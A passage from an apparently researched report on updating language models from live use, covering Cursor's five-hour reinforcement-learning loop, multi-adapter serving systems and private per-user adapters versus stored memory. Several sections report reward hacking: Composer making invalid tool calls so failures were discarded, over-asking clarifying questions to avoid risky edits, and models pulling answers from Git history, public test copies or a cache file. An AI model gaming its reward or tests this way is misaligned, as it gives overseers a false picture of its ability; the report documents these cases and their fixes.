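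RFT takes longer because the model must write answers at each step and the grader must score them. The example job in OpenAI's billing guide took six hours, and a slow grader can make a job on even a tiny dataset take that long. If the model needs two minutes to write its answers and the grader takes the full two minutes OpenAI allowed for a customer's own grading code, 100 steps take at least 6 hours and 40 minutes.

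Providers can shorten this by running steps in parallel. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks describes a system in which some GPUs generate answers while others train the model on finished ones. Some answers come from slightly outdated weights, which makes the training less exact, but Dzhulgakov thinks the benefit of keeping all the GPUs busy outweighs this.

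### Training on production records

Some services help customers collect training data from products already in use. Snowflake offers a gateway that records how a company's AI agents behave. The company can combine these records with human feedback and business results, such as whether an agent solved a customer's problem. It can then filter and label the records with Snowflake's software before training on them. The company still has to decide which results matter and write the script that controls the training.

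A company can also build this kind of loop from open-source software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a module for code-completion products. The module takes in requests, answers and users' decisions to accept or reject those answers, and returns updated weights to the product. The product's control software calls the module when needed, so the module doesn't have to run all the time.

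Scheduling the training is comparatively easy. A timer can start a job on any service that accepts commands from a program, and Tinker's saved states let each run continue from the previous one. GitHub's Copilot beta automated most of a training run but left customers to decide when to start it. A timer could have started the runs instead, though it would also have started them when there was little new to learn. The system by Xie and colleagues avoids this by updating a person's adapter only when it has been predicting that person badly.

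Repeated retraining can also distort the data. If last week's update made the assistant's answers shorter, this week's records contain mostly short answers, so the user has fewer chances to show that she liked the long ones. The provider could occasionally give her an answer from an older version for comparison, but it would expect those answers to be worse.

### Agents that run training jobs

AI agents are beginning to take over some of the work of supervising training. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's methods, Robinson (2026) describes researchers launching training runs by messaging agents in Slack. The agents watch the runs and page a researcher if something breaks, so that a fault doesn't waste six hours before anyone notices. Cursor has a team working to automate such chores. Snowflake also promotes agents as a way for companies without AI specialists to customise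 models.

These agents reduce the work of training, but someone still has to check that the tests measure the right thing. Robinson reports that models in training learned to find answers in a project's Git history, the record of earlier versions of its code, or in copies of public tests online. Cursor responded by hiding the history during public tests and limiting which websites the models could reach. It also keeps a private test, CursorBench, based mostly on work in its own codebase, which it excludes from training.

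Agents can help catch this kind of cheating. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model had to rebuild features missing from a codebase, and in one case it recovered a function's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor found and diagnosed such cases with monitoring agents. An agent maintaining one person's assistant would need similar checks, since most users couldn't tell from a rising test score whether the assistant had improved.

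### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor built its first fast loop for Tab, a feature that predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, when Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trained it on users' decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

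0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depended on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method assumes that the model learns from suggestions made by its current version, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect user responses before taking another step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer bad suggestions.

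Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Companies usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids having to guess how people will react.

Cursor updates its model in a cycle it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Software in the Cursor app records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting data again.

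The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release several versions in a day. As with Tab, Jackson and colleagues wanted this speed so that all or nearly all of the data would come from the version they were training. They expected older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helped.

Moving the new weights to the servers is a small part of the five hours. Composer 2 is about a terabyte, but a training step changes so few weights that the changes can be about 20 times smaller than the model. Dzhulgakov says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that sending the changes across the world usually takes less than a minute and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Cursor used the same transfer system for its real-time updates.

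Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, in Auto, the setting where Cursor picks the model. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for a response. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how much users would have noticed. The gains in quality are small, but a company that can make several updates a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

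### Two ways Composer cheated

The loop also gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success scored 1, failure scored −1, and the chance of success was 20%. A real attempt would score −0.6 on average, but an invalid call would avoid any penalty because the example would be discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and treating them as bad answers.

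The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour was often useful. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

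Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect than a simulation does, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. The argument is most convincing when there are many users, because a fall in editing across all of Cursor's customers stands out, whereas a fall for one developer might only mean that she spent the week planning. The ordinary update cycle may have been largely automatic, but in both of these cases people had to work out what had gone wrong and redesign the data rules or the reward.

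### Was the loop still running in late 2026?

The latest public confirmation that Cursor was updating Composer from live use every few hours appears to be from spring 2026. Cursor's Federico Cassano said so on the Sequoia Capital podcast, recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched. He was trying to shorten the interval while the team found the right settings, but expected to lengthen it later as Composer took on longer tasks. When Jackson and colleagues described the update loop, Composer typically got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but if an agent works for eight hours before anyone looks at the result, Cursor can't learn from that result in a five-hour cycle.

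Evidence from later in the year is inconclusive. In mid-2026, Robinson described A/B tests of different versions and said that Cursor sorts users' complaints and uses them to improve future models. That process sounds slower than the five-hour loop, but Cursor could have been running both. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (August) and *Presentamos Grok 4.7* (November) describe new models that it trained with SpaceX's AI division. Neither mentions real-time updates, but this is only weak evidence that the loop had stopped, since launch announcements focus on how a company built a model rather than how it adjusts the model afterwards.

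SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Composer 2 and 2.5 are both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that Cursor has told Congress it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. Cursor could run the same loop on a Grok model, but short cycles would be harder to use with Grok 4.7, whose training focused on tasks that take many hours.

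Cursor's users have also contributed to shared models by a slower route. Cursor reported that the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents. So users' data was still being used to train shared models in 2026, whether or not the frequent releases continued.

### Why everyone gets the same update

Each user's reaction gives the training program only a little information. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and the program can compare the attempts, but a real user normally sees only one. If she complains, the model may have made a mistake, or her request may have been unclear. Jackson and colleagues found the reward so noisy that they needed large batches to see progress.

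Averaging over N independent reactions reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so the average of a million reactions from many users is 100 times less noisy than the average of 100 reactions from one person. If one Cursor update uses 2 billion tokens, someone who exchanges 50,000 tokens a day with a chatbot would need about 110 years to produce enough for one update. A developer whose agents process 5 million tokens a day would need 400 days. A private adapter could be trained on far fewer tokens, because it would only have to learn one person's habits, but one person could hardly produce enough data to update it every five hours with Cursor's method.

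A shared model also takes less testing. Cursor runs one set of tests on each new version and then releases it to everyone. A provider with a million private versions would have to test each one, including for safety, or accept that some users would get worse models.

A/B tests are especially difficult with one person. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations needed from each version is

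n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the starting rate and δ is the difference that the test should detect. Suppose a developer keeps 80% of the model's edits, and an update improves this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. The test needs about 7,700 edits from each version. At 50 edits a day, it would take about ten months, by which time the provider would have replaced both versions many times. If a private update raised the rate from 80% to 90%, about ten days would be enough. Private updates are therefore much easier to test if they make a large difference to the person, and nobody can assume that they will.

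Feedback that identifies a specific mistake could reduce the amount of data needed. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a method similar to the self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point in the session. It then trained the model to respond without the reminder as it would have with it. This training targeted the mistake directly, whereas a single failed call among hundreds would barely change the final reward.

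Cursor used this method on a shared model for writing style, coding style and tool use. A provider could also apply it to one person's corrections. A comment such as "Use British spelling" gives the model far more information than a thumbs-down, so a private update might need only a few such comments. But the comments would also work as notes in the prompt, without any training.

### Versions for particular organisations

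Jackson and colleagues wrote in March that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Their loop suits this because Cursor could train each version only on the interactions of the people who would use it. No such version appears to have reached customers by early December 2026.

A lack of data wouldn't explain this for large companies. If 1,000 developers each used 5 million tokens a day, they would produce 2 billion tokens in less than ten hours, enough for a daily update even at Cursor's scale. Running separate tests and servers for each customer would be a bigger obstacle. Cursor also spent the year changing owners and training larger general models, so it may have had other priorities. Or it may have found that agents learned enough about a company by reading its code.

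One reason to want separate versions, though, is that users differ over when an agent should question an instruction and when it should just carry it out (Robinson). A shared model trained on everyone's reactions will tend towards a compromise, which may annoy people at both ends. Adding more users makes the average more accurate, but not a better fit for someone who wants something unusual.

### What a fast loop signals

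Cursor has shown that a company can change the weights of a model in commercial use several times a day without stopping the service. A provider of nightly private updates would need many of the same parts, including automatic collection of feedback, tests that can block a release, and quick replacement of the old weights. But Cursor had a strong reason to build them all for a shared model, and its loop avoids the hardest problem for a private service, which is learning reliably from one person's data.

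Fast shared updates could reduce the demand for private ones. Suppose users reject 20 of every 100 answers, 15 because of faults that would bother anyone and five because of personal taste. If shared updates fix ten of the common faults for every user, a private update has at most ten rejected answers left to fix instead of 20, and only five of those are due to personal taste.

Cursor's five-hour loop is therefore barely evidence for or against per-user updates, and shortening it to one hour would change little. Organisation-specific versions that retrained automatically, without the customer's engineers, would be a stronger signal, because Cursor would have had to make updates work with smaller batches and separate tests.

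## How can shared hardware train and run a separate adapter for each customer?

Cursor's servers can all load the same weights because every user gets the same update. If each user had a separate complete model, the provider would have to store all of them and would lose the main source of efficiency in running a language model, which is using one GPU to answer many people at once. LoRA adapters restore most of that efficiency, but a service with one adapter per person would still strain the hardware in ways that a service for businesses doesn't.

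### Why separate models waste a GPU

A model first processes the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt keeps a GPU busy even for a single request, but writing the answer doesn't, because for each new token the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory and does very little arithmetic with them.

If 32 people are waiting for a token from the same model, the GPU can batch their requests, reading the weights once and using them for everyone. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, found that with short texts a step took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for 32, so the GPU time per token fell by a factor of 27. With longer texts the step went from 17 milliseconds to 34, a 16-fold reduction per token. Batching helps less with long texts because the GPU also has to read each request's own attention cache, the stored intermediate results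 for the text so far.

Thirty-two separate models share no weights, so the GPU would have to read all 32 sets to give each person one token, which would take about 352 milliseconds. It also couldn't hold them all. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so five copies nearly fill an 80-gigabyte GPU.

### Sharing the large multiplication

Work on serving usually treats the input to a layer as a row of numbers, *x*, which reverses the order of an adapter's two small matrices. Leaving out the scaling factor, the layer's output is

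y = x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

The server computes xW for the whole batch in one large multiplication, because all customers share the base model's W. It then computes xAB separately for each request, using that customer's A and B, and adds the result. It multiplies x by A first and then by B, which avoids computing AB, a matrix as large as W. At rank 8, multiplying by A reduces 4,096 numbers to eight, and multiplying by B brings them back to 4,096.

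For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, W takes up 33.6 megabytes and a rank-8 adapter takes up 0.13 megabytes. A batch of 32 requests with 32 different adapters therefore reads 33.6 megabytes of shared weights and 4.2 megabytes of adapter weights, which is 12.5% more than the base model alone. With 32 full models, the batch would read over a gigabyte for this matrix.

The server could also merge one customer's adapter into W, answer that customer's requests, then subtract it and merge the next. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU spent so much time switching between them.

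### Two systems from 2023

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA methods, notes that different users' adapters can't be applied in a single batched multiplication, as the base weights can. If the server runs the adapters one after another, each multiplication is too small to keep the GPU busy.

Punica sorts the batch so that requests for the same adapter sit next to each other, then runs all the groups' multiplications at the same time. It launches the same GPU program twice, first to reduce 4,096 numbers to the adapter's rank and then to expand them again. For 64 requests, the adapter calculation took 116 microseconds when each request used a different adapter and 40 when they all used the same one. Both times are short compared with the rest of the layer's work, so Punica generated about 1,044 tokens a second on a 7-billion-parameter model in either case.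 Chen and colleagues reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, which could batch only requests for the same model, with two extra milliseconds of delay per token.

S-LoRA reduces the gaps, too small to use, that can form in GPU memory when attention caches and adapters share it. Caches grow as the model generates text and are deleted when it finishes, while adapters of different ranks are loaded and removed as customers' requests change. S-LoRA divides the free memory into equal pages, each big enough for one row of numbers as wide as the model's layers. A cache for a text of *S* tokens needs *S* pages per stored matrix, and an adapter matrix of rank *R* needs *R* pages, so either can use whichever pages are free. The server keeps all the adapters in its main memory and copies to the GPU only those it needs. It also fetches adapters for queued requests before those requests run.

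On one A100 GPU, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. Throughput fell so little because the number of adapters in use at any moment hardly changed. The test used artificial traffic in which some adapters received far more requests than others.

### What serving software does now

When Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with vLLM in 2023, vLLM, an open-source serving engine, had no adapter support. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a request can now name an adapter as if it were a separate model, and the engine can process that request alongside others for the base model or different adapters. The engine can also load an adapter while running, or replace one with a newer version under the same name. Replacement is meant mainly for reinforcement learning, where the weights change constantly, but a nightly personal update would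 need the same feature. *LoRA Adapters* warns against enabling runtime loading in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment, so a public service would have to build its own protections.

Other software coordinates many copies of an engine. Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment* describes a server that fetches adapters from cloud storage, keeps a limited number near each copy of the model (16 in the sample configuration), and drops the one that has gone unused the longest. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the guide for its Dynamo system, describes sending each request to a machine that already holds the right adapter. NVIDIA still labels the feature experimental for SGLang, another engine. A small company can therefore build a multi-adapter service largely from existing software, whereas in 2023 doing so would have been a research project.

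### MinT's million adapters

The largest published test comes from Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), a system for training and serving adapters on shared base models. Its basic unit is the adapter revision, a fixed copy exported at a particular point in training. For each customised model, MinT records the compatible base version, the latest training state and every exported revision, so an operator can undo a bad update or resume training even if the original machine is no longer available.

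In May 2026 Mind Lab reported building a catalogue of a million adapters for Qwen3-30B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. The build took 38.5 hours without errors, and all 256 adapters in a sample opened correctly. This tested storage and lookup, and the files didn't belong to a million customers. Measurements on one four-GPU server show that very few of the adapters can be in use at once.

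| Where the adapter is | Number of adapters | What a request has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 1,000,000 | Fetching the file and loading it into the engine |
| The server's ordinary memory | Up to 550 | A move to the GPU |
| The current GPU batch | Up to 64 in the tests | Nothing |

Storage is the easy part, since a million small adapters of 8.4 megabytes each take up 8.4 terabytes. Mind Lab's adapters had a rank of only 1 but took up 105.58 megabytes each because they covered all of the model's experts, so its catalogue of a million came to about 105.6 terabytes. At the $0.10 per gigabyte per month that Huynh reported for Tinker, storing them would cost about $10,600 a month, or one cent per adapter. Keeping 30 old revisions of each would raise the monthly cost per adapter to about 33 cents, so a provider would probably delete most old revisions.

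MinT also speeds up the handoff from training to serving. The usual alternative is to merge the adapter into the base model, then save and load the result as a complete model. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the merged file was 8.06 gigabytes and took 72 seconds to prepare and load. The adapter was 252 mebibytes and took 0.04 seconds to load into an engine that already held the base model. Including the time to generate test answers, using the adapter made the handoff 18.3 times faster on this model and 2.85 times faster on the 30-billion-parameter one. Once loaded, however, the merged models generated text faster. On the smaller model, the speed was about 21 tokens a second with merging and 16 with a separate adapter. Merging can therefore still make sense for a customer with heavy, steady traffic, but hardly for one person.

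### Training several adapters together

Customers can share the base model during training too. MinT's trainer works on one adapter at a time. To switch, it saves the current adapter's weights and training state and loads the next one's, while the base model stays in GPU memory.

Running several reinforcement-learning jobs together on shared hardware saves time because one job can use hardware that another leaves idle. In a single job, the training hardware is idle while the model writes answers, and the hardware that writes answers is then idle until the weights are updated. Mind Lab ran three jobs one after another and then together on the same hardware. Running them together cut the total time from 51 minutes to 29 on a 4-billion-parameter model (a 1.77-times speedup) and from 169 minutes to 117 on a 30-billion-parameter model (1.45 times), with no increase in peak memory.

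*MARLaaS* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a system from Huawei, ran up to 32 tasks at once. Generating answers and waiting for tools took 10 to 100 times as long as updating the weights, so the system generates answers for many adapters in the same batch and does the updates one at a time. Each task waits for its own latest weights before generating more answers, so it never learns from answers generated with outdated weights.

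With a 14-billion-parameter model and a search task, this cut training time by 85%, from 24.5 hours to 3.7, compared with a slow baseline that used separate chips for generating and training. Compared with a baseline that used the same chips for both, which took 12.7 hours, the saving was 71%. Yu and colleagues also report up to 4.3 times better hardware utilisation, but in that case the average rose only from 1.6% to 6.7%, so most of the capacity was still unused.

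A provider that trained on people's emails with supervised fine-tuning would probably gain less from this overlap, because the answers already exist, so there is no long generation stage to fill. It would still save the memory and loading time of a separate base model for each job.

### Waiting for an adapter to load

When someone returns after a few hours away, the server will often have dropped her adapter, and she has to wait while it loads. In Mind Lab's tests, 16 requests for 16 missing adapters had to queue, and the first adapter was ready after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23 seconds.

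Loading was slow mainly because each file contained 37,248 separate blocks of numbers, most of them tiny, and the engine had to create and register an object for every block. The files were only about 111 megabytes each. Mind Lab packed the same numbers into 672 blocks, which made the file only 5% smaller but cut the time to load it into the engine from 1.4 seconds to about 0.16, a speedup of 8.5 to 8.7 times.

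Loading is only one part of getting a new adapter ready, and the other steps can slow down people already using the server. When Mind Lab added new adapters from the packed catalogue to a busy server and made them available immediately, one in twenty of the existing users' requests waited 24 seconds or more for a first token. MinT instead prepares new adapters gradually and makes them available only when they are ready. This reduced the 24-second wait to 9.6 seconds, but preparing 32 adapters took almost seven minutes, or about 13 seconds each.

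At that rate, one server could prepare roughly 6,800 adapters a day. If a million people used their assistants every day and each person's adapter had to be loaded once a day, the provider would need about 148 such servers, or nearly 600 GPUs, though these servers could also answer requests while loading adapters. Huynh's figures imply that 450 older GPUs could train a million small adapters in a day, so putting the adapters into service might take as much hardware as training them.

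The limited cache also makes it hard to keep the GPUs busy. With 64 adapters already loaded, Mind Lab's server could take two requests a second, or 172,800 a day. It started every answer within five seconds, with answers of at most 64 tokens. If 550 people kept their adapters in memory all day and each made 20 requests, they would use only a sixteenth of this capacity. To use the rest, the provider would have to keep swapping adapters in and out of memory.

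Individual users tend to send several messages in a row. A provider could start loading a user's adapter when she opens the app, before she has finished typing, and keep it loaded until she has been inactive for a while. This would hide much of the delay from her, but the server would still have to load and hold the adapter.

### Crowded batches and uneven ranks

In Punica's tests, the number of different adapters in a batch hardly affected speed. The effect was larger in newer tests with bigger batches. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent vLLM batches of 256 requests and changed only the number of adapters. Going from 8 to 128 adapters raised the time per token from 22 to 49 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 36 to 80 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter one.

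Part of this is avoidable. vLLM reserved enough GPU work for each adapter to serve the entire batch, even when that adapter had only a few requests. An adapter with ten requests needed one block of work and got 16. Matching the reservation to the busiest adapter's load cut the time spent on adapter calculations by about 28%.

Li and colleagues also tried dropping the adapter partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. On a set of medical questions, this skipped 92% of the adapter calculations during writing and lowered accuracy by 0.63 percentage points, but dropping the adapter early reduced accuracy more on arithmetic and science questions. With both changes, throughput rose by up to three times, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.9% of its original value. This method may work poorly for a private adapter that carries someone's writing style, since the base model could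 return to its own style before the end of a long email.

A business service can often group requests because many of them use the same adapter. In a per-user service, nearly every request in a batch would need a different one. In Mind Lab's planning sketch, serving 2,300 people active at once, each with a separate adapter, would take 36 servers because each batch can include at most 64 adapters. The volume of text alone would require only 15 servers.

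Adapters also slow each other down when their ranks differ. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, served a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 one on a 7-billion-parameter model. The small adapter's 95th-percentile wait for a first token was 84% longer than when the server handled only rank-8 requests. GPU programs for mixed batches set their working size by the largest rank present, which slows the small adapter. Their system puts adapters of similar rank on the same machines and moves them as demand changes. It handled up to twice the traffic and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs to meet the same targets.

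This drawback matters more for businesses than for individuals, because business customers choose different ranks for different tasks, while a provider of personal updates could give everyone the same rank.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, an adapter that covers the experts needs a separate part for each expert, even though each token uses only a few of them. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) calculates adapter sizes for several models at rank 64.

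| Base model | Experts per layer | Size of the base model | Size of one adapter | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | None | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama3 70B | None | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

An adapter for Qwen3 30B is about a tenth the size of the model. A million of them would take up 6.2 petabytes, over 700 times the 8.4 terabytes that a million small adapters take up. MinT's rank-1 adapters for a model of this kind are about a sixtieth the size of the Qwen3 30B adapter, as the LoRA formula predicts.

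When too few adapters fit in GPU memory, requests queue for space. Chen, Ruan and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight GPUs. When only a small fraction of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for a first token. Adding copies of the base model doesn't help much, because each copy takes up most of the memory on the GPUs added to run it. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs that all copies of the base model can use. The base model and adapter GPUs exchange intermediate results at every layer while the base model continues its own calculations. On average, the system could accept about three times as many requests within strict time limits.

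Many of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling, are mixtures of experts, so a provider can't easily avoid the problem. It could leave the experts unchanged and adapt only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines Lab found that such adapters learn less well. Rank-1 adapters would also avoid the problem if one person's habits fit into so small a change.

### Text that adapters cannot share

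Services often put the same long instructions at the start of every user's prompt. If all users share one model, the server can process those instructions once and reuse the attention cache for everyone. If each user has a private adapter, the server has to compute and store a separate cache for each adapter because, as *ForkKV* (2026) points out, adapters with different weights produce different caches from the same text.

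These caches can be much larger than the adapters. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) measured a cache of 940 megabytes for about 8,000 tokens on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, over 100 times the size of an 8.4-megabyte adapter. A user's own history would need a private cache in any case, so the extra memory use comes from text that users have in common, such as general instructions and tool descriptions.

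Rajput tested a shortcut in which the base model processes the prompt once and every adapter reuses that cache, although it differs slightly from the one the adapter would produce. The adapter processes only the last token of the prompt before it starts to answer. For an 8,000-token prompt, the wait for the first token fell from 486 milliseconds to 30, not counting the one-time work of building the cache. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. With a second adapter trained from a different starting point, the loss was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Reading comprehension scores on long texts fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points.

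Sharing only the cache for the opening instructions, and letting the adapter process everything after them, did not measurably reduce arithmetic performance. This case is more useful for a personal assistant, because its users share those instructions. But the test used one small model, and the program copied the cache for each adapter, so it saved time but not memory. *LRAgent* (2026) proposes keeping one shared cache from the base weights, plus a compact addition for each adapter. This should also save memory, as long as the adapters' caches are similar enough.

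### Who uses this capacity

The best production figures come from Jaiswal and colleagues, who studied a week of traffic in October 2025 at a business they call Company X. The company used over a thousand adapters to support hundreds of products with millions of customers. For one popular base model, the five most-used adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received less than 1%.

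Company X had a thousand adapters and millions of customers, so it wasn't giving each person one. Its traffic also shows why multi-adapter serving works well for businesses. The company can merge the five popular adapters into their own copies of the model and let the rest share machines. A per-user service would have no popular adapters to merge, because even its heaviest user would make only a tiny share of the requests. Tests like S-LoRA's, in which some adapters are much more popular than others, therefore probably overstate how well the same hardware would serve individuals. The figures are over a year old, though, and cover only one company.

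A catalogue can reach a million adapters without serving a million people. Mind Lab lists product variants, business customers, old versions kept for rollback, research experiments and personalisation among the reasons a catalogue grows. A company with 3,000 business customers that saved a new revision for each of them every night would pass a million in less than a year. *JoyNexus* (2026) uses the same design to train robot models. Its tenants share a base model and have private modules for their own robots' movements.

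Multi-adapter systems therefore show that per-user weights are feasible, but they are weak evidence that anyone is about to offer them. Mind Lab's stated interest in personal models is slightly stronger evidence than a general-purpose server would be, but building the storage first doesn't prove there is demand. Production traffic with nearly as many active adapters as users would be much stronger evidence. So would engineering aimed at individuals, such as loading an adapter when its owner opens an app, because a company with a thousand business customers would have little use for it.

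## Does a private adapter serve a person better than stored notes or a shared model?

On public tests, a private adapter usually beats a shared model that has no information about the user. Its lead over a model that retrieves from the user's history is smaller and less consistent, and some newer methods beat both while training far fewer parameters per person. The large assistants store text about their users and don't appear to train weights for individuals.

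### What assistants remember in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations, usually at the user's request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 launch notice for the current version, that these notes went stale and missed things nobody had thought to write down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, which goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes. For example, if a note says the user is going to Singapore in July, by August it is changed to say that she went.

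OpenAI reports that upgrading ChatGPT's memory improved results on its own tests. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over long periods from 52.2% to 75.1%. Judging by OpenAI's description, all three gains came without private weights.

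ChatGPT can draw on relevant material from past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail when that seems likely to improve an answer (OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*). Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. If they leave the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may also train on their chats and memories, but that training updates the shared model.

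Anthropic's Claude has one memory for ordinary chats and for Cowork, its agent for computer tasks. Users can see what it holds by topic and edit or delete any of it (Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). By default it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics. Users can switch those on, but Claude still won't save a social security number or immigration status (Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude searched old chats through tool calls the user could see, while ChatGPT put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. Google's Gemini can also refer to past chats.

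Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, state flatly that the major platforms never update weights for individual users. No exception seems to have appeared since May.

Apple's and Google's systems can already load adapters onto the language model that ships with the phone, but the phone's maker or an app's developer trains those adapters, and every user gets the same ones. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites only research examples of adapters trained on the phone owner's data.

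### One adapter per person, tested

Most of the evidence on private adapters comes from LaMP, a public benchmark from 2024. Each task provides a set of users, a history for each user, and new questions with the user's real answers. In the film task, for example, the history contains film descriptions and the tag the user gave each film, and the model chooses one of 15 tags for a new film. In other tasks, the model sorts news articles, predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a product, or writes a headline, paper title or tweet as the user would have. Researchers score the written answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's text and the user's.

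OPPU (One PEFT Per User), a method from Tan and colleagues, gives each user their own adapter. It has become the standard private-adapter baseline for newer methods. The usual alternative is retrieval, which finds the most relevant items in the user's history and puts them in the prompt.

Sui and colleagues, at Samsung Semiconductor and Rice University, compared these and several other methods in October 2026, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The shared model in the table was trained on the task with other people's data but has no information about the user.

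| Task and measure | Shared model | Retrieval | Private adapter (OPPU) | Generated adapter (P2P) | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, % right | 47.0 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 52.1 | 64.5 |
| News categories, % right | 78.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| Star ratings, average error | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
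| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

The private adapter beat the shared model on every task. Compared with retrieval, it was clearly better on film tags, ratings and paper titles, slightly better on headlines, barely better on tweets, and worse on news categories. The last column shows results for the method that Sui and colleagues designed, which came first on all 12 of their measures (two per task). Its accuracy on film tags was 9.3 points higher than retrieval's and 2.6 points higher than OPPU's, but it led retrieval by only half a point on news categories.

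### How much of an adapter is personal

LINEUP builds on the finding, described earlier, that users' separate adapters are largely alike. Sui and colleagues examined two other things before designing it.

A direction that helps a person on some questions usually doesn't help her on all of them. Differences between questions from the same user accounted for 82.7% of the variation in how useful a direction was on film tags, and 61.3% on news categories. An ordinary private adapter applies the same change to all of a person's questions, so that change will often be in the wrong direction. Something individual does remain after removing the patterns that go with particular labels. Corrections worked out from a user's own history carried over to her new questions better than corrections from another person's history.

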